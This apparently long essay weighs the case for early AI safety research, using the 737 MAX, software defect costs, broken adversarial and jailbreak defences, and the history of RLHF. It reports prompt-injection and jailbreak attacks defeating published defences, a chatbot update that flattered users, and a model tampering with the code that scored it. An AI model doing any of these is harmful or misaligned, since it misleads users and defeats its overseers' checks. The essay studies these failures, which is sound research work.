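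The repair was also fairly simple. The new software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overpower it. Regulators let the MAX fly again with the same airframe and engines, but required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. Late attention to safety was so expensive because Boeing had already delivered hundreds of aircraft when the flaw came to light, and two of them crashed.

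When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, engineers already knew that a system able to push an aircraft's nose down should not depend on one sensor. Hendrycks and colleagues blame safety shortcuts, pressure on inspectors and the need to keep up with competitors. If they are right, the MAX is better evidence that companies neglect safety methods they already have than that new methods take a long time to develop. More safety research would not have helped much unless it also made the shortcuts less attractive.

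### The cost of late repairs in software

Programmers make a similar claim about early decisions. They say that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. The software engineer Barry Boehm popularised this idea in 1981 with a chart showing that the cost of a fix on a large project rose about a hundredfold before delivery. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) call it the delayed issue effect in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* They surveyed a small group of professional programmers about eleven supposed laws of software engineering. The most popular was that mistakes in a system's requirements cost least to fix early and most to fix once the system is in use.

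The published evidence that software errors cost far more to fix late was much weaker than people's belief in it. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book, whose chart used data from large systems at four companies in the 1970s. A 2004 paper on NASA projects presented nine sets of figures as study results. Menzies and colleagues found that only one of the nine, Boehm's, had real project data behind it and that four were fictitious examples.

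They then tested the effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded how they spent their time and at which stage they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers divided the time spent on each review, inspection or test by the number of defects it dealt with. For example, if three people spent half an hour on a review and found three defects, each defect counted as 30 minutes of work.

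To count as "very much" harder to fix, a defect had to take longer at a late stage than at all the earlier stages put together. By this demanding standard, a fix that took 10 minutes at each of three stages and 25 minutes at the fourth would not count, even though the time had more than doubled. But the overwhelming majority of the results showed no significant increase of any size. Menzies and colleagues suggest that better tools may be the reason. Researchers first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still used punched cards, and changing a program is much easier now.

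This is good evidence against a universal law, but the projects were very different from the Internet or an airliner. Half of them lasted 61 days or less, and a typical team had six or seven people. The study also covers only repairs made before delivery. Menzies and colleagues argue that the effect should still have shown up, because the cost in Boehm's data had already risen steeply before delivery.

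All the teams also used the Team Software Process, in which programmers check their own work and colleagues then inspect it before testing begins. Two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed the process. They argue that it is mostly a way of recording what a team does and could not have removed such a large effect. They may be right, but people who believe in the effect recommend this kind of frequent early checking. Late repairs may have taken little effort partly because these teams had already caught serious mistakes.

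The evidence from larger systems is mixed. People from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as they did early on, but the raw data are unavailable, so outsiders can't check the figures. On a missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice as much effort as changes to the code or tests. Boehm credited the developers' policy of dealing with the riskiest parts of the architecture first, so even this result supports starting early.

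One possible explanation for all these cases is that how hard a mistake is to fix depends more on how many people and products rely on it than on how old it is. A small team can correct an unreleased program in an afternoon, but Boeing had to ground hundreds of aircraft, and network operators are still waiting for one another to act.

### Learning from accidents

Flying became extremely safe even though the aviation industry made many mistakes. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, the rate was one for every 13.7 million, or about 39 times lower. Much of the improvement came from investigating crashes. Flight recorders preserve evidence, independent investigators publish what they find, and regulators can make every airline fix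 the same fault.

Military flying became safer too. *Military Aircraft Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the rate of the most serious accidents fell from about 4.3 per 100,000 flying hours in 1975 to 1.5 in 1995. We can't credit all of this to lessons from accidents, because the Pentagon had required contractors to look for hazards in advance since 1969. Jones, who looked at the Navy's falling accident numbers, was unsure how much each had contributed. The F/A-18 fighter had an extensive safety programme and crashed much less often than planners expected, but this is only one example.

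The older method, which Jones calls "fly-fix-fly", was to build an aircraft, wait for something to go wrong and fix it. It worked badly for the first long-range ballistic missiles. In the early 1960s the US Air Force division responsible for them lost five missile silos and at least five people during testing and installation, and few launches succeeded. Aircraft designers had relied on pilots to handle failures in flight, but a missile has no pilot. Investigators traced many of the accidents to poor design, planning and management. In April 1962 the Air Force issued its first formal requirements for finding hazards before they caused accidents, and applied them to the Minuteman missile.

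Learning from accidents also takes time. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It told pilots how to respond to a false reading but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first. By then, investigators knew roughly what had gone wrong, but Boeing had not yet fixed it.

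A lesson also loses value when the technology changes. According to Leveson, early in the twentieth century a basic discovery took an average of thirty years to become a commercial product. She says it now takes two or three, and the product may be obsolete in five. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a two-year investigation still protects many passengers. A two-year investigation of an AI model would probably describe a system that its developer had already replaced, though the findings would still help if the next model had the same weakness.

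For most AI failures, learning from accidents may well be enough. If a customer-service program gives bad advice, the company can find out what happened, correct it and compensate the customer. Learning from accidents is not enough when the first accident is too large to accept, when millions of copies share the same fault and can all fail before anyone reacts, or when nobody can work out the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues make the first of these points about regulation, arguing that rules written in response to a catastrophe can help prevent later ones but come too late to prevent that one.

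### Which AI choices can developers reverse?

Developers can change a good deal about an AI model by retraining it. If a model helps too readily with dangerous requests, for example, the company that runs it can train a new version and switch every user over without asking them to do anything, which is much easier than recalling an aircraft. But retraining is less precise than editing a program, so developers have to test whether it removed the fault or only the examples they knew about.

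Once other people have downloaded a model's published weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, and retraining the model to be safer does not change them. Any safeguard that has to be in the model must therefore be there before publication.

In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside tools and data. Like the Internet's routing protocol, its first version left out a security check. It had no standard way to establish what a user had authorised a model to do. The designers added one in March 2025, when the protocol was four months old and relatively few products depended on it. The same change would have been much harder after ten years of use.

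The basic method of training is the hardest choice to classify, and the argument for starting the whole research field early depends heavily on it. In principle, a company can change its method whenever it trains a new model, without waiting for others to agree, but its staff, software and specialised chips all suit the current method, as do its competitors'. A safer method that produced equally capable models at a similar cost could spread within a few generations. If the safer method were slower or more expensive, the first company to adopt it would fall behind, and the industry might keep the unsafe method for as long as network operators kept unsigned routes.

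## Adversarial example defences that passed review and later failed

Before a company can switch to a safer training method, someone has to show that it is safer. Hendrycks and colleagues want methods to be "age tested" as well as reviewed by experts, and they cite Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem to explain why.

### Kempe's eleven years

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians admired it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen found the flaw in it eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced the first successful proof in 1976, 97 years after Kempe's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this history more loosely, writing that Kempe's proof went unchallenged "for years",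 a century before anyone proved the theorem.

The dates are correct, but it isn't clear that the passage of time exposed the mistake. Kempe had shown that every map contains a region with five neighbours or fewer. His argument worked for regions with up to four neighbours but failed for those with five. Heawood noticed this without needing any discovery made after 1879. The mistake may have lasted eleven years because mathematicians seldom rechecked a proof they admired. Appel and Haken's proof also contained a significant error, which Ulrich Schmidt found when he checked about 40% of one part of it for his master's thesis, published in 1981. Appel and Haken later corrected the error.

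A thorough search in 1879 might therefore have worked as well as waiting eleven years. Machine learning provides a much better record for testing this than a single Victorian proof does, and Nicholas Carlini, who helped write the 2021 agenda, helped create that record.

### Three rounds of broken defences

Suppose a program correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An adversarial example is a second picture, which a person can hardly tell from the first, that someone has altered so that the program gets it wrong. If *x* is the original, *y* its correct label and *f* the program, then the altered picture *x*′ satisfies

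‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*

where *ε* limits the size of the change. One common limit lets each pixel value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that small alterations to a picture can make deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI, misclassify it. The same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one network. Researchers had already been studying attacks on simpler learning programs. Biggio and Roli's 2017 review, *Wild Patterns*, traced the subject back more than ten years.

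By 2018, researchers were regularly publishing defences at leading peer-reviewed conferences. One of these, ICLR, accepted 13 defence papers that year. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no mathematical proof. Six failed completely and a seventh failed partly. These defences had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find without eliminating them. The paper appeared in February 2018, at most a few months after the defences were accepted.

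The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had tried an early version. The stronger version that survived in 2018 looks for the network weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

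Here *δ* is the change to the picture, *L* measures the network's error, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner step finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Under attack, a network trained this way labelled 47% of a standard set of small pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered pictures. The inventors' claims about the defence held up, but 47% is too low to be secure.

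In 2019 Carlini and collaborators published guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. To check whether matters had improved, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure. Most gave no protection. Five of the defence papers date from 2020, seven from 2019 and one from 2018, so the defences failed between a few weeks and about two years after publication. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected to find that defences were "undeniably" improving.

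Language models have related weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections and defeated all of them, with success rates above 90% for most. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked. The reported success rate against Meta SecAlign was 2%, but Nasr's team reached 96% in the same setting. Meta SecAlign was three months old at the time, and StruQ, another of the 12, was twenty months old. Some of the others were commercial products, such as Google's Model Armor, so these results are not purely a test of academic review.

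| Re-examination | Defences examined | Failed | Time from publication to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | A few months at most |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13, some only partly | A few weeks to about two years |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12, most at success rates above 90% | Three months and twenty months in the two cases above |

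In all, 32 of the 34 defences failed at least partly. This is not a failure rate for the whole field, because the defences in the 2020 study were chosen to illustrate different ideas. The 2018 result, seven failures in nine, is the closest to a field-wide rate because it covers every accepted paper of its kind at one conference.

Carlini also worked on all three studies, so much of the record comes from a small group of researchers who are very good at breaking defences. But other people can check their results. The 2020 team published its code and wrote beforehand to the teams behind all thirteen defences. Twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.

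### Testing by time or by attackers

Peer review clearly made these defences look safer than they were, and on that point the record supports the 2021 agenda far better than Kempe does. Carlini blames the difficulty of the task, a shortage of qualified reviewers and weak incentives. Each main conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, so some inevitably went to reviewers who did not know how to judge them. The inventors had little reason to look hard for flaws, because someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

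Time alone does not solve any of these problems. The 2020 team broke all thirteen defences in two months, using well-known techniques. Even if all four members worked on nothing else, that is less than three person-weeks per defence. A company could pay for that much scrutiny just before a release, and would learn more from it than from leaving a defence in print for ten years without a competent attack.

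It had taken years, though, to produce people who could do the job in two months. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had to invent new techniques in 2018, which Tramèr and colleagues could use two years later. This part of testing has to happen in sequence, because somebody has to build a defence before attackers can learn from it, and try an attack before the next defence can take account of it. A company that started from nothing in 2020 would probably have needed several rounds of attack and defence, however many people it hired. Nobody knows how much faster a bigger effort would have gone.

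The researchers' skills remained useful after the defences had failed. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken defences for image classifiers in 2020, both worked with Nasr to break the language model defences in 2025. By then Carlini worked at Anthropic, and the team also included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This fits Ord's 2014 advice to prioritise training people over specific research.

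Good testing habits carried over less well to language models. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences whose inventors had tested them with attacks designed for that particular defence rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, though many of those tests were poor. Yet Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that inventors of language model defences typically tested them against a fixed list of known attacks, or against weak attacks designed without the defence in mind.

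Even a good test can lose its value once people know about it. In 2018, Athalye and his co-authors listed five warning signs that a defence only looks strong, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Even so, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs.

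### An early start without a solution

The history of research on adversarial examples also complicates the case for starting safety research early. The field began well before most people had used a chatbot, and it grew very large. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of the list. Yet *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published at a leading conference in 2026, describes even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to pictures, as largely unsolved. Researchers also do not fully agree on the cause. Goodfellow and his co-authors offered an explanation in 2014, and theoretical work continues in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

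If each paper counts as one unit of work, Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model implies that a further tenfold increase, to about 137,000 papers, would be worth no more than going from one paper to ten. This calculation is crude, particularly because many of the papers are about attacks. But it suggests that starting a few years earlier, at the same small scale, would not have made much difference.

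The defences may have failed partly because researchers worked on too narrow a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues were already advising them in 2021 to focus less on tiny changes to inputs. For example, someone who writes malicious software only has to get it past the detector, and has no reason to make it look almost identical to a harmless program. Researchers chose small changes because they could define and measure them, and because a network that can't cope with small changes is unlikely to cope with large ones. The choice was reasonable, but it is also an example of Ord's nearsightedness. The main threat to language models turned out to be text of any length and content, where the idea of a small change means very little.

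A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the network's answer, so even a cleverer attacker can't overturn the guarantee within that limit. The proof doesn't cover anything outside that limit, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes attacks on certified defences. For language models, Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences on similar formal foundations, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer or a sensible limit on what an attacker may type.

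Adversarial training has also had modest lasting success. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) calls it one of the few defences to keep any advantage under rigorous testing, "despite its poor performance". It also credits stricter tests with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that attract attention. Kempe's failed proof contributed more to later work, since Heawood used its method to prove that five colours are always enough, and the method became an essential part of the successful four-colour proof. Carlini complained in 2020 that there was no deep new lesson to learn from the thirteen broken defences, because they failed in the same way as earlier ones.

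Some researchers are more optimistic about the present. They point out that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones, and that companies now combine several safeguards, all of which an attacker must get past. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users and that ordinary attacks may well succeed less often. But they argue that resistance to the best attacks has barely improved, and that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers, although a determined attacker could still get through when the team combined several detectors.

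Whether partial protection is good enough depends on the danger. Stopping most jailbreak attempts is probably adequate if the worst result is an insulting poem, but if a jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, one success in a thousand attempts may be too many. None of the 34 defences came close to that standard under attack. Other early safety research proved more useful in practice, so robustness may be an unusually hard case, but it still shows that a long lead time can be necessary and not be enough.

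## Human-feedback training and the fate of early safety research

Human-feedback training, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best-known case of early safety research that ended up in an everyday product. It began as a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and in 2022 it went into ChatGPT. Its inventors published their results at each stage, so the dates show how long it took to get from idea to product.

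### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the Internet. This makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful, because a web page that contains a question may well continue with more questions instead of an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's model GPT-3 into one called InstructGPT in three steps:

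1. People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it earns higher scores.

The formula that links rankings to scores resembles the rating system for chess players. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

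P(a person prefers A to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model that pursues high scores too hard will find answers that score well and read badly. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story from Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, about an OpenAI model that earned rewards for positive sentiment. It ended up responding to every prompt with a description of a wedding party. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty from the score. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the model learns to maximise

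*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here *π* is the probability that the model now assigns to the answer, *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage of training, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts further from its earlier behaviour.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, says he first posted about training AI with human feedback in 2015. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, partly to interest people in the harder problems that come after it, such as what to do when a person can't tell whether an answer is good.

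The first demonstration came in June 2017, when a team at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, a program learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks without seeing the score. In about an hour, people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to express as a formula. Researchers had been training simpler systems on human feedback since at least 2009. The 2017 method improved on that work by requiring people to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

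Applying the method to language took longer. Christiano tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published one in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, it could continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style, and people preferred its text to the original model's nearly nine times out of ten.

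Its summaries were less impressive. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers" and lifted whole sentences from the original text. The researchers had told labellers, the people comparing the summaries, to penalise mistakes but not copying, and some may have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

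In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and supervised the labellers much more closely. The labellers now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate examples.

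In March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to the full range of tasks that OpenAI's customers were trying. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Its main training run used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. It also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to rely on text the user supplied. But it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias, and when users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

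OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, using conversations as well as single answers, and released it at the end of November 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that the chatbot had 100 million users by January.

ChatGPT came about five and a half years after the Atari paper and about seven years after Christiano's 2015 post. Both lead times are much longer than the couple of years Ord found in business. But some of that time was spent waiting for better language models, which other people were building for other reasons. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and InstructGPT followed less than two years later. A company that had ignored the subject until 2020 would have had to repeat the earlier experiments, but it might have finished them quickly because it would have had a good language model from the start.

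In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that the argument against his work he finds most compelling is that "you could have just waited". Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. For example, he had hoped to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. This was a clear case of nearsightedness, because he knew the subject as well as anyone and still underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about a hundred.

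He also says his target dates for the first language model projects were about 2.5 times too optimistic. If that is typical, researchers who start just early enough by their own estimates will finish too late. This is an argument for starting sooner, even when the true lead time is fairly short.

### Models that please their judges

Human-feedback training rewards whatever people prefer when they compare two answers, which isn't always good for them. The "smart copiers" of 2019, summarization models that mostly copied sentences from the source text, were an early example. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it was too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough.

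A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and its other results looked good, so it released the update.

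Researchers had described the underlying weakness more than five years earlier. The lead time depends on what the method is supposed to achieve. Developers had a popular assistant that mostly followed instructions five and a half years after the Atari paper, but after nearly eight years they still could not reliably train a model to please people only by being useful.

Ouyang and colleagues chose to improve existing systems, which gave them quick evidence of what worked. They admitted from the start that this did not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. For example, if a person can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, the reward model will learn to reward both.

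### Two early research agendas

We picked this example because it succeeded, so we can infer little from it about early safety research in general. A fairer test is to look at what researchers listed as important before anyone knew which work would succeed. Two well-known research agendas date from the years just before the Atari paper.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

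| Problem | What the robot might do | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | Now a practical worry with programs that edit files or send messages. Developers rely mainly on limited permissions and requests for confirmation |
| Reward hacking | Stop looking, so that it sees no mess | Developers and outside testers look for it in new models |
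| Scalable oversight | Learn badly because its owner can check only a little of its work | Human-feedback training is a partial answer. The term now also covers supervising systems whose work people struggle to judge |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Most of the specific methods belong to robotics. Developers of language models rely more on isolated test environments |
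| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Broader training data has helped a good deal, and researchers also build detectors for unusual inputs |

All five problems are still recognisable ten years later. Reward hacking has become more common as companies train models on tasks that a program marks. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its score.

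Progress on solutions was less even, and some of it came from work on capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training on large general datasets makes models both more accurate and more robust. They show that image classifiers tend to get better at detecting unusual inputs as their ordinary accuracy improves. They still think early work on such detectors helped, because the techniques are more mature than they would otherwise have been.

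The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, took a much more mathematical approach. Its agenda, first published in 2014 and reissued in 2017, concerned how an ideal reasoner should behave. Its questions included how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, how a machine could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to make a machine corrigible, meaning that it would not resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off.

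MIRI's researchers made progress on the first question. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a procedure that eventually gives sensible probabilities to unproved statements, although it is far too slow to use in practice. No major AI company is known to train its models with this mathematics. The idea of corrigibility has lasted better, and Anthropic uses the word in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. But MIRI's 2015 paper on the subject offered no fully satisfactory way to build a corrigible machine, so developers mainly took from it a clear description of the problem. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

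Christiano suggests another reason why early work goes unused. He says that a lot of older alignment research dealt with parts of the problem that human-feedback training solves, and that much of it would be necessary only if this training needed an impractical number of human judgements. It didn't, so researchers no longer needed the alternatives. His post gives no examples, which makes the claim hard to check.

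The two agendas together contained about ten topics, and only one clearly led to a method that most chatbots now use. This count is rough and leaves out whatever else the researchers learned. The results are better than those of defences against adversarial examples, nearly all of which failed under attack. But anyone who funded a topic at random in 2016 would probably have got a good description of a problem and no solution.

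### Horse manure and the motor car

Early solutions can also become useless because the technology changes. New York had more than 100,000 working horses in the 1890s, and their manure spread disease. City planners could either restrict horses, which would have stopped the city from growing, or find better ways to clean up after them. Working on better cleanup would have been sensible, but much of that effort would have been wasted because motor vehicles replaced the horses.

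By 2018 some people were arguing that AI safety methods would become obsolete along with the features of machine learning they depended on. A change in methods can eliminate a problem, as cars did with horse manure in cities, or it can leave the problem in place but make the old solution useless. Runaway horses and cars both hit pedestrians, but traffic lights and airbags have little in common with anything that made horses safer. According to this argument, several basic features of machine learning were likely to be obsolete within decades, including reinforcement learning, training a system first and using it afterwards, and gradually adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors.

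Eight years later, developers still rely on all three. That is weak evidence against a prediction about decades, and the field did change greatly in the meantime. In 2017 researchers tested safety methods mostly on programs that played games or moved simulated robots, but by the end of 2022 the systems that mattered most were chatbots. Human-feedback training survived the change because it needs only a person who can say which of two outputs is better, whether they are backflips or summaries, and a system that can learn from a reward.

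Defences against tiny changes to pictures depended on a measure of how different two inputs are, which text lacks. Much of MIRI's mathematics concerned idealised agents that reason from explicit principles, whereas companies went on to build networks whose reasoning nobody designed. So before the technology changes, a funder can get some idea of whether a proposed method will remain useful by asking how many features of today's systems it depends on. People who raise the objection generally accept that the most philosophical safety research would survive a change of technology. They are less sure about practical research, but the history of human-feedback training is evidence that it can survive too.

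A method's assumptions can stop holding even if the technology stays the same. Human-feedback training relies on people being able to recognise good work, and they will be unable to do so for more and more tasks as models improve.

### Did the research speed up AI?

Some people in the safety community think human-feedback training did more harm than good. They argue that it made language models much easier to sell and so brought dangerous systems closer. The InstructGPT results give this some support. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the training made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did, and concluded that spending more on alignment was then a better investment than building larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

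Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities" and give training on users' preferences as one example. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy them may become more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure how much a new method improves both safety and ordinary performance, and favour methods that improve safety while adding little to ordinary performance.

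Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought human-feedback training was not yet very important to companies' profits, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought somebody would have developed it anyway. In his view, it was unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and he compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and unpopular. He argued that if AI systems seemed less capable than they were, the world might get a shock later, when people discovered what the systems could do and investment rose suddenly.

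He argued that the benefits were substantial. Researchers can't easily study how human feedback fails until somebody has made it work, and few people will listen to warnings about subtle failures while the obvious ones remain. Several more ambitious proposals, including debate, use the same technical parts. In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

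One commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that human-feedback training was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had produced the equivalent of $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and released it in a form many more people could easily use. He thought people had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out soon anyway.

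Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement once they compared figures. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks, to human-feedback training.

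Ord's forecasts imply that each year of delay lowers a safety project's chance of being in time by about four percentage points. For a project due to finish between 2031 and 2038, a 16-week speed-up would therefore reduce that chance by a little over one point, and a one-week speed-up by less than a tenth of a point. The loss would be small for any one project, but it would affect all of them at once.

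The evidence on how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success is poor. Commenters compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one with the full reinforcement learning step and one without. Christiano had seen modest differences between them, but OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users in February 2023, as an example of what happens without human-feedback training, but he relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

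A second critic, commenting under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed the method anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have, because it sped up AI. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. He was right that the critic's argument is too simple. But if the method would have arrived soon without him, his work did less good and less harm, so he can't use this point to dismiss the speed-up and still claim the full safety benefit.

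The critics' argument is stronger when applied to future research choices than to past ones. By 2022, human-feedback training improved the product so much that OpenAI had its own reasons to pay for it. Methods that pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, by making a system safer without making it more capable, usually add less to what a company can sell.

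## Why competing companies may spend too little on safety

Much safety research, unlike human-feedback training, doesn't increase sales. A company might do too little of it for three reasons. Rivals and the public can use published findings without paying for them. An accident may injure people whom the company will never compensate. And in a race, a careful company may lose its lead to a rival that takes less care.

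Each cause of underinvestment needs a different remedy. Public grants can pay for research whose benefits go to others. Liability, insurance and rules about what companies may release can protect outsiders from accidents. If companies are racing each other, the remedy is rules that bind all of them at once, or something that makes coming first less valuable.

### A study that no company will pay for

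Suppose that five companies train advanced models and that a study of some safety problem would cost $10 million. Once published, the findings would be worth $4 million to each company and $30 million to everyone else. The total benefit would be 5 × $4 million + $30 million = $50 million, five times the cost. But a company that paid for the study would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, so no company funds it.

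They could share the cost. If all five paid 2, each would come out 2 ahead. But any one of them would do better by staying out and getting the benefit of 4 for free. The other four could pay 2.5 each and still gain. A second company could drop out for the same reason. If a third did, the last two would have to pay 5 each for a benefit of 4, and the study would not happen.

Even if the five companies cooperated fully, they would ignore the 30 in benefits that goes to everyone else. If the study cost 25, they would turn it down because it is worth only 20 to them, although its total benefit of 50 is twice its cost. A grant can fix either problem. At the original price of 10, a grant of more than 6 would persuade a single company to do the work.

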